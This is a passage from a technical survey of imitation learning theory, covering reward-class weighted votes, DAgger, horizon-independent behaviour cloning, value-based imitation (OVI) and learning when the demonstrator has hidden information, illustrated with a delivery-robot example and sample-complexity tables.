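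Repeating the recorded answer would work in this example, so these results do not rule out every method based on likelihood. But likelihood depends on how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, and a reward class contains no information about that.

### A weighted vote among rewards

A simple alternative is to choose each answer by majority vote among the rewards that the demonstrations have not ruled out. Assume for now that every reward is 0 or 1 and the demonstrator is always right. The learner makes a mistake only when no answer has reward 1 under all the remaining candidates, so the demonstrator's answer then rules out at least one of them. The learner therefore makes at most |𝓡| − 1 mistakes, which is a poor guarantee when the class 𝓡 is large.

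The vote can be this bad. Suppose there are 499 kinds of parcel and 1,000 candidate rewards. The true reward accepts only the locker. The other 999 accept the tray for every kind. They also accept the locker, except that a separate pair of them rejects it for each kind. For each new kind, the tray gets one more vote than the locker, so the robot wrongly chooses the tray. The operator then shows the locker, which rules out only the pair that rejected it. If each kind arrives once, the robot makes 499 mistakes. In ordinary classification, each question has one correct answer, so a wrong majority would all be ruled out. Here most of the candidates that voted for the tray survive because they accept the locker too.

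Joshi and colleagues solve this problem by giving every reward a weight, which starts at 1. For each possible answer, the learner adds up the weights of the rewards that accept it. It gives the answer with the largest total, then sees the demonstrator's answer. It sets the weight of every reward that rejects the demonstrator's answer to zero. It doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's, and leaves the other weights unchanged. The table shows this method applied to the parcels.

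| Kind of parcel | Weight for tray | Weight for locker | Robot's choice | True reward's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 999 | 998 | Tray (mistake) | 2 |
| Second | 997 | 997 | Tray, if it loses the coin toss (mistake) | 4 |
| Third | 995 | 997 | Locker | 4 |

From the third kind on, the locker always wins, so the robot makes at most two mistakes instead of 499.

The rule works in general because it never adds more weight than it removes. It adds weight to rewards that accept only the demonstrator's answer and removes all the weight of rewards that accept only the learner's. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the removed weight is at least as large, and the total never rises above |𝓡|. The true reward never loses weight, and its weight doubles with every mistake, reaching 2ᴹ after M mistakes. That weight can't exceed the total, so M is at most log₂|𝓡|.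 With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

The doubling happens even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was wrong, so a reward can gain weight when it scores a correct answer as wrong. The weights serve to keep the number of mistakes low under every reward that fits the demonstrations, including the true one, rather than to estimate which reward is true. The learner can therefore do well without resolving the ambiguity that makes inverse reinforcement learning difficult. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) applies the same bound to a learner that must produce valid strings of an unknown language after seeing examples.

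To learn from a fixed set of demonstrations, the learner goes through them once and stores the policy it had at each step. It then answers each new question with a stored policy picked at random. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner's loss is at most (16 log₂|𝓡| + 12 log₂(2/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not depend on the number of possible answers or on how many of them are correct.

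### Demonstrators who make mistakes

If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, setting weights to zero could eliminate the true reward, so Joshi and colleagues use a gentler update with a step size γ below 1. For a given candidate reward, let a be how far the learner's answer falls short of the best possible answer, and let b be how far the demonstrator's answer does. The learner multiplies that candidate's weight by (1 + γ)ᵃ(1 − γ)ᵇ. With γ = 0.5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the weight rises by 11% because the learner did much worse than the demonstrator under this reward.

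The number of demonstrations needed now depends on Δ, an upper limit on the demonstrator's average shortfall under the true reward. With m demonstrations, the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator shrinks roughly as √(Δ log|𝓡|/m) + log|𝓡|/m. The table gives the number of demonstrations the full bound requires for 1,000 candidate rewards and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Limit on the demonstrator's average shortfall | Sufficient demonstrations |
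|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | About 4,500 |
| 0.01 | About 19,000 |
| 1 (no limit) | About 1.1 million |

The requirement grows with accuracy, as 1/ε for an optimal demonstrator and as 1/ε² for an arbitrary one. The designer also has to choose Δ in advance because the right step size depends on it.

### Choosing a reward as a game

The idea of keeping weights over possible rewards is older. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) applied it to tasks with many steps and known dynamics. Like Abbeel and Ng, it assumed a reward linear in k known features. With such a reward, a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations can never do much better than the demonstrator.

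Syed and Schapire instead set up a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the feature weights that make that policy look worst compared with the demonstrator's. The weights cannot be negative, so the designer must know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how much it matters.

The learner can always at least break even. Under any weights the opponent picks, the best policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's, and the minimax theorem implies that the learner is no worse off for choosing first. The learner can do better if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. Suppose the operator takes a detour through two puddles, and the features count moves and wet cells. A shorter, dry route is better on both features, so the robot can choose it without knowing how many extra moves avoiding a puddle is worth.

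In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights. It then shifts weight away from features on which that policy beats the demonstrator and towards those on which it does worse. The final policy is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows as ln k, compared with k ln k for the 2004 algorithm. The number of demonstrations needed also grows as ln k.

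If each candidate reward is a feature, the feature weights become weights on rewards, and the older algorithm applies to one-step questions. Joshi and colleagues believe that its guarantee carries over, but that it needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations even when the demonstrator is optimal. Their own rule reduces this to order 1/ε. It is also simpler because it updates the weights after each demonstration, whereas the older algorithm compares each new policy with the average over all demonstrations.

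### Fine-tuning language models

Companies usually fine-tune a language model on example answers by maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues question this approach when users want one good answer, because the model has to learn the writer's wording, layout and choice of method as well as what makes an answer correct. They suggest modelling correctness directly, for example with a network that scores a question and answer together.

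Studies of fine-tuning find that maximum likelihood narrows a model's answers, but this does not confirm the argument for reward classes. According to *SED-SFT* (2026), maximum likelihood pushes the model towards the single answer in the data and greatly reduces the variety of its output. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same effect on small datasets, where the model neglects other plausible answers. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, however, a model that settles on one correct answer has succeeded. The failure in their examples is a wrong answer, and their evidence for it is mathematical, without experiments on language models.

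Their bound also gives little information about networks of realistic size. A scoring network with N 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2³²ᴺ rewards, so the bound for a billion parameters is 32 billion mistakes. Implementing the rule directly would require storing a weight for each reward, which is impossible. The rule also starts with equal weights, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to turn that knowledge into a reward class.

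### Two answers instead of one

A program that writes code can produce several versions and use automatic tests to pick one that works. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that returns k answers and earns the reward of the best one, and compares that reward with the reward of the demonstrator's single answer.

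The paper's main example has one question and two possible answers, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 60% for ε = 0.05. Guessing is right only half the time, which is not good enough, so the learner has to find out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. By a standard approximation, this takes about 65 demonstrations for 95% confidence. If ε is ten times smaller (0.005), the demonstrator is right 51% of the time and the learner needs about 6,800 demonstrations, roughly a hundred times as many. A learner that can return two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can return both and always include the correct one.

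In general, two answers do not cover every possibility, so the learner still needs some data. For any demonstrator and k of at least 2, Chakraborty and Ma prove that it is enough to have

(3 ln|𝓡|/ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1)/ε

demonstrations. For 1,000 candidate rewards, two answers and ε = δ = 0.05, this is (29.9 + 9.0 + 1)/0.05, or 798 demonstrations. With ten answers it is 380. The corresponding bound for one answer was about 1.1 million. Part of this huge difference comes from looser constants in the one-answer bound, but the difference between 1/ε and 1/ε² is real. Chakraborty and Ma prove that no learner restricted to one answer can avoid 1/ε² for arbitrary demonstrators.

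Their learner also uses a weighted vote. It picks its answers one at a time, always adding the answer with the most support among rewards that its earlier answers do not satisfy. Suppose again that rewards are 0 or 1. With two answers, the learner multiplies a reward's weight by 1.5 if only the demonstrator satisfied it and by 0.75 if only the learner did. Because of how it picks answers, the rewards only the learner satisfied weigh at least twice as much as those only the demonstrator satisfied, so the total weight never grows.

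A loss to the demonstrator and a win together multiply a reward's weight by 1.125. Under any of the 1,000 rewards, the learner's losses can therefore exceed its wins by at most 17, because a larger gap would push that reward's weight above the permitted total. With one answer, the same formula gives factors of 1.25 for a loss and 0.75 for a win. The argument then fails because the product of these factors is below 1, so wins could offset an unlimited number of losses.

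The 798 demonstrations are enough when one true reward is fixed before training. A designer might instead want one policy that matches the demonstrator under all 1,000 rewards at once, for instance because users want different things. The bound is then 1,213 demonstrations for two answers and 795 for ten. The requirement still grows as 1/ε, but at high accuracy, going beyond two answers may bring no benefit.

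All of this assumes that something reliably picks the best answer afterwards. Tests can often do this for code, but a robot can put a parcel in only one place. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much an imperfect selector would worsen the results.

### Rewards with continuous weights

The bounds so far depend on the number of candidate rewards, so they don't apply to rewards with real-valued weights, such as Abbeel and Ng's, which allow infinitely many candidates. Rounding the weights to a finite grid leaves a small error on every question, and reducing that error with a finer grid adds many more candidates. Even with the best grid spacing, the total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removes this growth by combining grids of every fineness in a single vote.

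Each candidate accepts any answer that it rates within some tolerance of the best, and finer grids have smaller tolerances. Every grid contains a candidate so close to the true reward that it accepts every optimal demonstration. If this candidate also accepts the learner's answer, the learner's loss is at most twice the tolerance. Any larger loss doubles the candidate's weight, which can happen only a limited number of times because the total weight never grows. Large losses are few because coarse grids have few candidates. Finer grids allow more losses, but these are smaller, and the sum over all grids is finite however many questions the learner answers.

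For a linear reward with ten features and a finite set of answers to each question, the total loss is at most 48 times the largest possible loss on one question. About 1,600 optimal demonstrations are enough to bring the average loss below 5% of that largest loss with 95% confidence. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of features, and Dewasurendra proves that in general no learner can avoid this. A gentler update handles mistakes by the demonstrator, with additional loss proportional to the demonstrator's total shortfall.

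The method is hard to use in practice because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of features. Dewasurendra tested a small case with film ratings from ten users. Each of 256 questions offered ten films, and the demonstration was the one the user rated highest. The true reward came from a model fitted to the ratings, and the learner knew everything about this reward except one angle. The learner's total loss averaged 3.53, compared with 14.82 for the demonstrations and 7.74 for a learner that kept a single estimate of the angle. The test doesn't show how well the method works for users whose tastes the model fails to capture, because the true reward was guaranteed to be in the class.

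The answer that wins the vote may also not score highest under any single reward in the class, so the learner can give good recommendations without forming a coherent estimate of what the user wants.

### When no candidate reward is right

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) shows how badly a learner can do without realizability. Its example has one question, three possible answers and three candidates, each accepting a different pair. If one candidate is right, a learner can avoid making more than one mistake.

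Now suppose that the set of correct answers changes from round to round, and that the demonstrator shows each of the three answers equally often, at random. Any learner must give some answer, say answer 1, at least a third of the time on average. An adversary can then make only 2 and 3 correct whenever the demonstrator shows either of them, and only 1 correct whenever the demonstrator shows 1. The candidate "2 or 3" exactly matches the set of correct answers in two thirds of the rounds. The learner cannot discover this pattern because it sees only random demonstrations, and it is wrong at least four ninths of the time. Over 900 rounds, it makes about 400 mistakes while the best candidate makes about 300, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

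More feedback solves the problem. If the learner also finds out whether its own answer was correct, its excess mistakes grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. If it sees the full set of correct answers each time, its expected number of excess mistakes in this example stays below two.

Pour and colleagues also criticise how Joshi and colleagues measure success when no candidate fits every demonstration. Joshi and colleagues judge the learner by the candidate that accepts the most demonstrations. But a candidate that accepts every answer always ranks first, and by its standard no learner ever makes a mistake.

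An error that is small everywhere does less harm than an adversary who changes the correct answers. Syed and Schapire's guarantee, like that of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, weakens only in proportion to the largest such error. Syed and Schapire's weakens by twice that error, summed over the run with discounting.

### From one step to many

The one-step results of Joshi and colleagues also cover longer tasks with deterministic dynamics, because the learner can treat a whole sequence of actions as a single answer. Examples include a language model that writes by adding one word at a time to the text, and a robot whose wheels never slip, so that each list of moves leads to one route. The learner need not know the dynamics, as long as it has a finite list of possible dynamics that includes the true ones.

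This reduction fails when the robot slips at random. The robot then needs an action for every cell it might reach, and the same policy can produce many different routes. The learner therefore needs the dynamics as well as a reward class. Syed and Schapire only sketch an extension to unknown dynamics. The operator's recordings show how the wheels behave along the routes the operator took, but the best policy for a candidate reward may take the robot off those routes. Modelling the demonstrator's value function, as Viano and colleagues do, avoids modelling the dynamics separately.

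## What must the learner be able to represent when a task takes many steps?

In a one-step task, a learner that answers wrongly loses only the reward for that question. In a longer task, a wrong move also changes where the learner goes next and may lead it to states the demonstrator never visited. For years, researchers saw this as the main reason to let a learner ask questions while it acts, but more recent work suggests that task length matters less than what the learner can represent.

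### How small errors add up

Suppose the delivery robot should stay in the left of two parallel corridors for 40 steps. At each step, its cloned policy has a 1% chance of crossing to the other corridor by mistake. The policy treats the two corridors alike, so the robot stays in the wrong one until another mistake takes it back. The chance that it is in the wrong corridor after t steps is (1 − 0.98ᵗ)/2. Over 40 steps, the robot on average crosses 0.4 times and spends 6.4 steps in the wrong corridor. Doubling the task to 80 steps more than triples the average time in the wrong corridor, to 20.4 steps.

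This example follows a formula in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which also gives the general bound. If a policy disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of the steps in the demonstrator's own runs, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost over H steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most H²ε. One factor of H arises because the policy can err at any step, and the other because one error can spoil all the steps that follow. For H = 40 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 16. In the worst case, the extra cost does grow with the square of H.

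### Labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In the first round, the operator drives and the robot fits a policy to the recordings. In each later round, the robot drives, and the operator notes which way they would have gone in every cell it reaches. The robot adds these labels to its data and fits a new policy to all of it. At the end, it keeps the policy that does best on validation runs. The operator can also drive for some steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with cells a better one would never enter.

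The guarantee depends on u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. After roughly uH rounds, one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uHε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best policy in the class on the states that the robot visited during training. On an open floor, a wrong move wastes about two moves, so for H = 40 and ε = 0.01 the first term is 0.8, compared with 16 for cloning. Next to the stairwell, one wrong move can ruin the rest of the run, so u can be as large as H, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

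Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner's policy was a linear function of the pixels. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all similar and none included recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds with one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. Its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings had no examples of getting unstuck.

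### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

The quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate per step as given, without considering how the learner arrived at it. In the corridor example, suppose the operator stays left on 20 recorded trips of 40 steps. These recordings have a probability of 1 under the operator's policy, but only 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.0003, under a policy with a 1% chance of crossing at each step. A learner that picks the policy with the highest likelihood will therefore reject the faulty one if the operator's policy is also in its class. Longer trips increase the harm an error can do, but they also make faulty policies easier to detect because each recording contains more steps.

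Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turned this into a theorem about behaviour cloning with log loss, which is another name for maximum likelihood. Suppose the total reward of a run lies between 0 and G, the demonstrator is deterministic, and the policy class Π contains the demonstrator's policy. With n recorded runs, the learner's loss is at most

8G ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

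with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon does not appear. For the class of 4¹⁰⁰ policies with one direction per cell, about 23,000 trips are enough to bring the loss below 5% of G with 95% confidence, whether a trip has 40 steps or 4,000.

The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the demonstrator behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same on the learner's runs as on the demonstrator's. The recordings show the demonstrator's runs, so they provide evidence about this chance. The learner loses at most G on a run with a disagreement.

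Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction cannot improve on this in general. On some tasks with only two candidate policies and easily corrected mistakes, every method, interactive or not, has a loss of order H/n when each step is worth up to 1. But DAgger can help if the robot may use a different rule at each of 40 steps, because the class then has 4⁴⁰⁰⁰ members and the bound rises to about 890,000 trips. If the demonstrator acts at random, the loss may shrink only as 1/√n, and interaction does not fix this in general either.

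Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards to keep the total constant. The learner's loss did not grow with the horizon, and in Beamrider it fell slightly. The loss did grow in a task where a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and longer sequences also seemed to need a more complicated policy.

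All this assumes that the class contains the demonstrator's policy. The linear steering rule in the kart game probably could not reproduce the person's steering, which may be why more laps did not help. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared cases where this assumption holds and where it fails in language models. They first improved a small model by reinforcement learning and used the result as the demonstrator for a copy of the original model, so the copy could represent the demonstrator's policy. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of maths problems, the copy matched the demonstrator's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrator's answers. On-policy distillation, in which the demonstrator scores answers the learner writes, was neither more accurate nor faster.

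When a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, provided the demonstrations for school-level maths problems, the fine-tuned learner performed well below it. This fits the theory but does not isolate the cause, because the first demonstrator began as a copy of the learner, so its answers were probably also closer to what the learner would have written.

### A simple value behind a complicated policy

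A class that cannot contain the demonstrator's policy may still contain the demonstrator's value function. Viano and colleagues study a learner that assumes only realizability, meaning that its class 𝓠 of candidate functions contains the demonstrator's value function Q_D. Q_D(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s if the demonstrator then takes over. It can differ from step to step because fewer steps remain later in a run. The learner never sees rewards.

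One of their examples shows how much the two assumptions can differ. In a version for the robot, a panel of ten lights hangs beside the loading bay. The operator follows a private rule, steering left round a pillar for half of the 1,024 light patterns and right for the other half. Left and right are equally good, and a third direction leads to a dead end. There are more than 10³⁰⁴ possible rules, and a policy class must contain all of them to cover every such operator. But all these operators have the same value function, which gives left and right the same value and the dead end zero.

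This works even if the operator isn't optimal. In the original example, the demonstrator always makes a second choice worth only half as much as the best one, and the value function is still the same for every rule. The example relies on left and right being equally good. If the lights showed which side was blocked, the value function would have to include the rule. The control problem is also easy, since a robot that always went left would do fine.

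For an optimal demonstrator, a value class is never more demanding than a policy class. Viano and colleagues show that Joshi and colleagues' method for turning a policy class into a reward class also works over many steps, producing a value class good enough for their algorithm. As before, the method can fail if the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 point per step and the other earns nothing, and the demonstrator picks the good one 90% of the time. The constructed function gives both actions the same value, so the learner picks each half the time and earns on average 16 fewer points than the demonstrator over 40 steps.

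### From the gap in value to a game

The algorithm starts from a standard identity called the performance difference lemma. Let π_D be the demonstrator's policy and π the learner's. Then

V(π_D) − V(π) = Σₕ E[ Σₐ (π_D(a | s) − π(a | s)) Q_D(s, a) ],

where the outer sum runs over the steps h = 1, …, H, and s is the state that the *learner* reaches at step h.

To see why, imagine that the robot drives for the first h steps and the operator then takes over. At h = 0 the operator drives the whole way, and at h = H the robot does. Moving the takeover one step later replaces one of the operator's choices with the robot's, and the operator still handles every step after that. This changes the value by the difference in Q_D between the two choices. Adding up the H changes gives the identity.

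For example, suppose the operator goes north in a cell where north and east are both worth 20 points and south is worth 18. A robot that goes south there 10% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per visit. A robot that goes east loses nothing, even if the operator rarely goes east.

The learner doesn't know Q_D, but it knows that Q_D is in 𝓠. If no function in 𝓠 gives a large gap between the demonstrator's actions and the learner's, then Q_D doesn't either. The learner can therefore treat the problem as a game against a critic, who picks the function with the largest gap. The learner then adjusts its policy in response. To measure the gap, the learner needs only the demonstrator's choices in the states that the learner itself reaches.

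### The algorithm, line by line

Viano and colleagues call their algorithm OVI, for "on-policy value-based imitation". It learns the policy for step 1, then for step 2, and so on up to step H. At each step h it does the following:

1. Run the policies already learned for steps 1 to h − 1 many times, and record the state reached each time. Ask the demonstrator for one action in each of these n states.
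2. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. Let the critic pick the function Q in 𝓠 with the largest total gap Σᵢ [Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) − Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) Q(sᵢ, a)], where aᵢ is the demonstrator's action in state sᵢ.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 for K rounds, then use the average of the K policies at step h.

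The table shows three rounds in a single cell where the operator goes north. The first candidate, Q₁, assigns the value 30 to north and east and 10 to the other directions. The second, Q₂, assigns 30 to north and 20 to the other directions. The step size is 0.1.

| Round | North | East | South and west together | Gap under Q₁ | Gap under Q₂ | Critic's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 7.5 | Q₁ |
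| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 5.6 | Q₂ |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 3.2 | Q₂ |

The robot moves north because that is the only direction that does well under both candidates. If Q₁ were the only candidate, the robot would go north and east equally often. It would still match the operator's value, because the two directions are equally good under Q₁.

OVI learns one step at a time because the policy for step h does not affect which states the robot reaches at step h, so the data from line 1 remain valid while that policy changes. An algorithm that adjusted all the steps together would keep changing the states on which it measured the gap.

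Averaging works because of a standard result about the update in line 4. Over K rounds, the learner's total shortfall in any state, measured by the functions the critic picked, is at most 2G√(K ln|A|), where |A| is the number of actions. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as 1/√K. The critic always picks the function with the largest gap in the sample, so the gap under Q_D can't exceed this average, apart from sampling error.

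### How many questions it takes

With probability at least 1 − δ, OVI comes within ε of the demonstrator's value after a number of questions of order

H⁵G⁴ log|A| log(|𝓠|/δ)/ε⁴,

up to further logarithmic factors. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the demonstrator's policy appears, so the private rule for the ten lights costs nothing extra.

But the number of questions depends steeply on the other quantities. Halving ε takes 16 times as many questions, and doubling the horizon takes 32 times as many, even if the total reward stays the same. For a 40-step task with four actions, 1,000 candidate functions and ε at 5% of G, the constants in the proof give about 32 million rounds per step and more than 10¹⁸ questions in total. No operator could answer that many, so the theorem shows which quantities matter but doesn't give a usable estimate of how many questions are needed.

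Viano and colleagues describe two variants that need fewer questions. OVI+ reuses the demonstrator's answers in every round but collects new runs of the learner, which reduces the number of questions to order H³G² log(|𝓠|/δ)/ε². The number of runs still grows as 1/ε⁴. Q-OVI swaps the two roles, so the critic adjusts gradually and the learner gives the best response. The numbers of questions and runs then both grow as 1/ε², but the algorithm must keep a weight for every candidate function, which is impractical for neural networks.

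### Why knowing the reward is not enough

A small class of rewards is enough for single-step tasks. Viano and colleagues prove that when a task has even two steps, the learner also needs a value function, even if it knows the reward exactly, can ask questions and has an optimal demonstrator.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely loading bays, each with two unmarked doors. One door leads to the mailroom, where a delivery earns 1 point, and the other to a storeroom, where it earns nothing. The robot knows this, but not which door is which. It can ask the operator or try a door itself, but either way it learns about only one bay. If it guesses in bays it has not seen, it needs about 2,300 runs to fail on fewer than 5% of deliveries. In the theorem, the number of runs is of order X/ε for a task with about X states. A value function would solve the problem at once, since it gives the correct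 door a value of 1 and the other 0.

This result does not apply when the learner knows the dynamics. When a language model writes text, for instance, the dynamics are known because each new word is added to the text so far.

### Why knowing the value is not enough without questions

The other lower bound concerns a learner that has only recordings. Suppose now that both doors lead to rooms where the robot can deliver the parcel. Each room has two slots, only one of which is correct. The operator knows the correct slot in both rooms, so both doors have a value of 1 in every bay, but the operator always takes the door to the north room. The class 𝓠 has two members, which differ only in which slot they rate as correct in the south room.

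A robot that chooses by value alone has no reason to prefer either door, so it enters the south room half the time. The recordings never show that room, so the robot picks the wrong slot there half the time and fails on a quarter of its deliveries, however many recordings it has. Using a task with two steps, three states and two candidate functions, Viano and colleagues prove a bound of exactly this size for every offline method that turns values into actions this way.

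If the robot instead copies the operator's choice of door, it must learn that choice separately for each bay, because the doors are unmarked. With 1,000 bays, it needs about 1,600 recordings to fail on fewer than 5% of deliveries. A more general theorem shows that any offline method needs on the order of X/ε recordings in the worst case, even with only two candidate functions and two steps. An interactive robot needs to ask only one question in the south room, and after that it no longer matters which door it takes.

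The table summarises what is enough in tasks with more than one step. "Enough" means that the amount of data grows at most polynomially with the horizon, the required accuracy and the logarithm of the size of the class. (For OVI, it also grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.)

| What the learner's class contains | Recordings only | Questions in states the learner reaches |
|---|---|---|
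| The reward | Not enough | Not enough |
| The demonstrator's value function | Not enough | Enough (OVI) |
| The demonstrator's policy | Enough (behaviour cloning) | Enough (DAgger) |

Recordings can be enough for a value class if an optimal demonstrator's runs cover the states the learner might reach. In the example, the operator would have to use the south room fairly often. Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet in practice.

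### Experiments with small networks

To test the theory, Viano and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train demonstrators on four standard control tasks from the Gymnasium library: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Each demonstrator was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners had two layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units, because the researchers assumed that a narrower network would be less able to represent the demonstrator's policy. The offline methods received 10 recorded runs, and the interactive ones had 10 rounds of questions. The researchers repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

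With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks. Their results worsened as the network shrank, while OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns values, generally declined faster than OVI. SPOIL's guarantee requires the class to contain the value function of every policy it might try while learning, which is a much stronger assumption.

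Both methods that learn values clearly beat both methods that copy actions on the cart and the two-part arm, but the two interactive methods did best on the pendulum and the spacecraft.

In a separate test on an artificial task, OVI succeeded without copying the demonstrator. As it received more data, its reward approached the demonstrator's, but its runs stayed as different from the demonstrator's as before. DAgger's runs gradually came to resemble the demonstrator's, but its reward improved much more slowly than OVI's.

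These results support the main idea but do not directly test the theorem. In the Gymnasium tasks, OVI used one policy for all steps and trained on a mixture of states from the learner and the demonstrator. Network width is only a rough measure of what a network can represent, and the experiments did not show that the small networks could represent the demonstrator's value function. The tasks are also simple, with at most a handful of actions or a single continuous control that the researchers divided into discrete values.

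### Language models and open costs

OVI could also make value-based learning more practical for language models. The weighted vote of Joshi and colleagues has to find the best complete answer to each question, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 words. OVI instead makes 100 choices among 50,000 words, each based on the value of the text so far. To use it, the designer needs a class that can predict how well the demonstrator would finish any partial answer, and a demonstrator that responds to the learner's own drafts. Viano and colleagues have not tested OVI on a language model.

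Several limitations remain even when the assumptions hold. The full algorithm stores a separate policy for each step, so its memory and computation grow with the horizon. Q-OVI can produce a single policy for all steps, but nobody has found an efficient algorithm that can. With OVI+ and Q-OVI, the number of questions grows with the third power of the horizon instead of the fifth, which is still steep. Log-loss cloning can avoid any dependence on the horizon when the class contains the demonstrator's policy, and Viano and colleagues do not know whether a value-based method could come close to this. They also leave open what happens when 𝓠 contains only an approximation of the demonstrator's value function.

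## What can be guaranteed when the learner cannot copy the demonstrator?

OVI works when the policy class is too small, but only if the learner can ask questions and can represent the demonstrator's value function. When neither holds, the reason the learner cannot copy the demonstrator largely determines what the learner can still achieve.

### Different senses, bodies and information

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from robotics. A human driver understands hand gestures at a junction, but a self-driving car may not recognise them. A humanoid robot has different joints and limbs from the person it imitates, so it can't reproduce their movements exactly. Even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing faults. The demonstrator may also have information that the learner lacks. Engineers often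 train a walking policy in simulation, where it has access to facts that a real robot cannot measure, and then train the real robot's policy to imitate it.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide the learner's loss into three parts. Optimisation error occurs when the search misses the best policy in the class, and more computation reduces this error. Finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations. Misspecification error remains even with a perfect search and unlimited data, because the class doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy. The delivery robot that could use only one direction per quadrant had misspecification error, since none of its 256 policies reached the mailroom.

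### Copying someone who knows more

Suppose the operator watches the floor through ceiling cameras. At one junction, either the left or the right corridor is blocked, equally often, and the operator always takes the clear one. The robot sees only the junction, which looks the same in both cases. Its recordings show left turns half the time and right turns the other half, so the cloned policy picks at random and takes the blocked corridor on half its trips.

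*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models. A learner that fits the demonstrator's probabilities as well as possible learns their average over the hidden information. Its remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information between the demonstrator's action and the hidden information, given what the learner sees. At the junction, this is ln 2, or about 0.69, per visit.

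Hidden information can make a large difference. In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters continued partial answers from its own failed attempts. It reached a correct answer 37% of the time without help and 77% of the time when it could see the reference solution. It was correct only 32% of the time with an unrelated solution, so the improvement came from the reference solution's content.

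Imitation also doesn't teach the learner how to get the missing information. The robot could look round the corner before choosing, but an operator with cameras never demonstrates this. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images. The demonstrator sees a crop of the relevant region, while the learner sees the whole image and must choose where to zoom in. The crop contains no extra pixels, but the demonstrations don't show when to zoom in, and in practice training on them suppresses zooming.

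The gap between the learner and the demonstrator is small if the learner can usually work out the hidden state from what it has seen so far. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure this by the *decodability error*, which is one minus the probability of the most likely hidden state given the learner's observations, averaged over its runs. Suppose the learner draws a hidden state from its current beliefs at each step and acts as the demonstrator would in that state. If the total reward is at most 1, the learner loses at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over all steps. With an error of 0.1% at each of 40 steps, the loss is at most 0.08.

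Random dynamics make the hidden state harder to track. In Song and colleagues' theoretical model, imitation competes well with reinforcement learning if the dynamics are deterministic, but random dynamics can leave an error that no amount of data removes. In their tests on simulated walking robots that learned from images, imitation became less competitive as they added motor noise. However, training the demonstrator with extra noise could improve the learner's results. This fits the idea that a demonstrator is easier to copy when its actions change smoothly from state to state, because confusing two similar states then does less harm.

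### Choosing the closest policy

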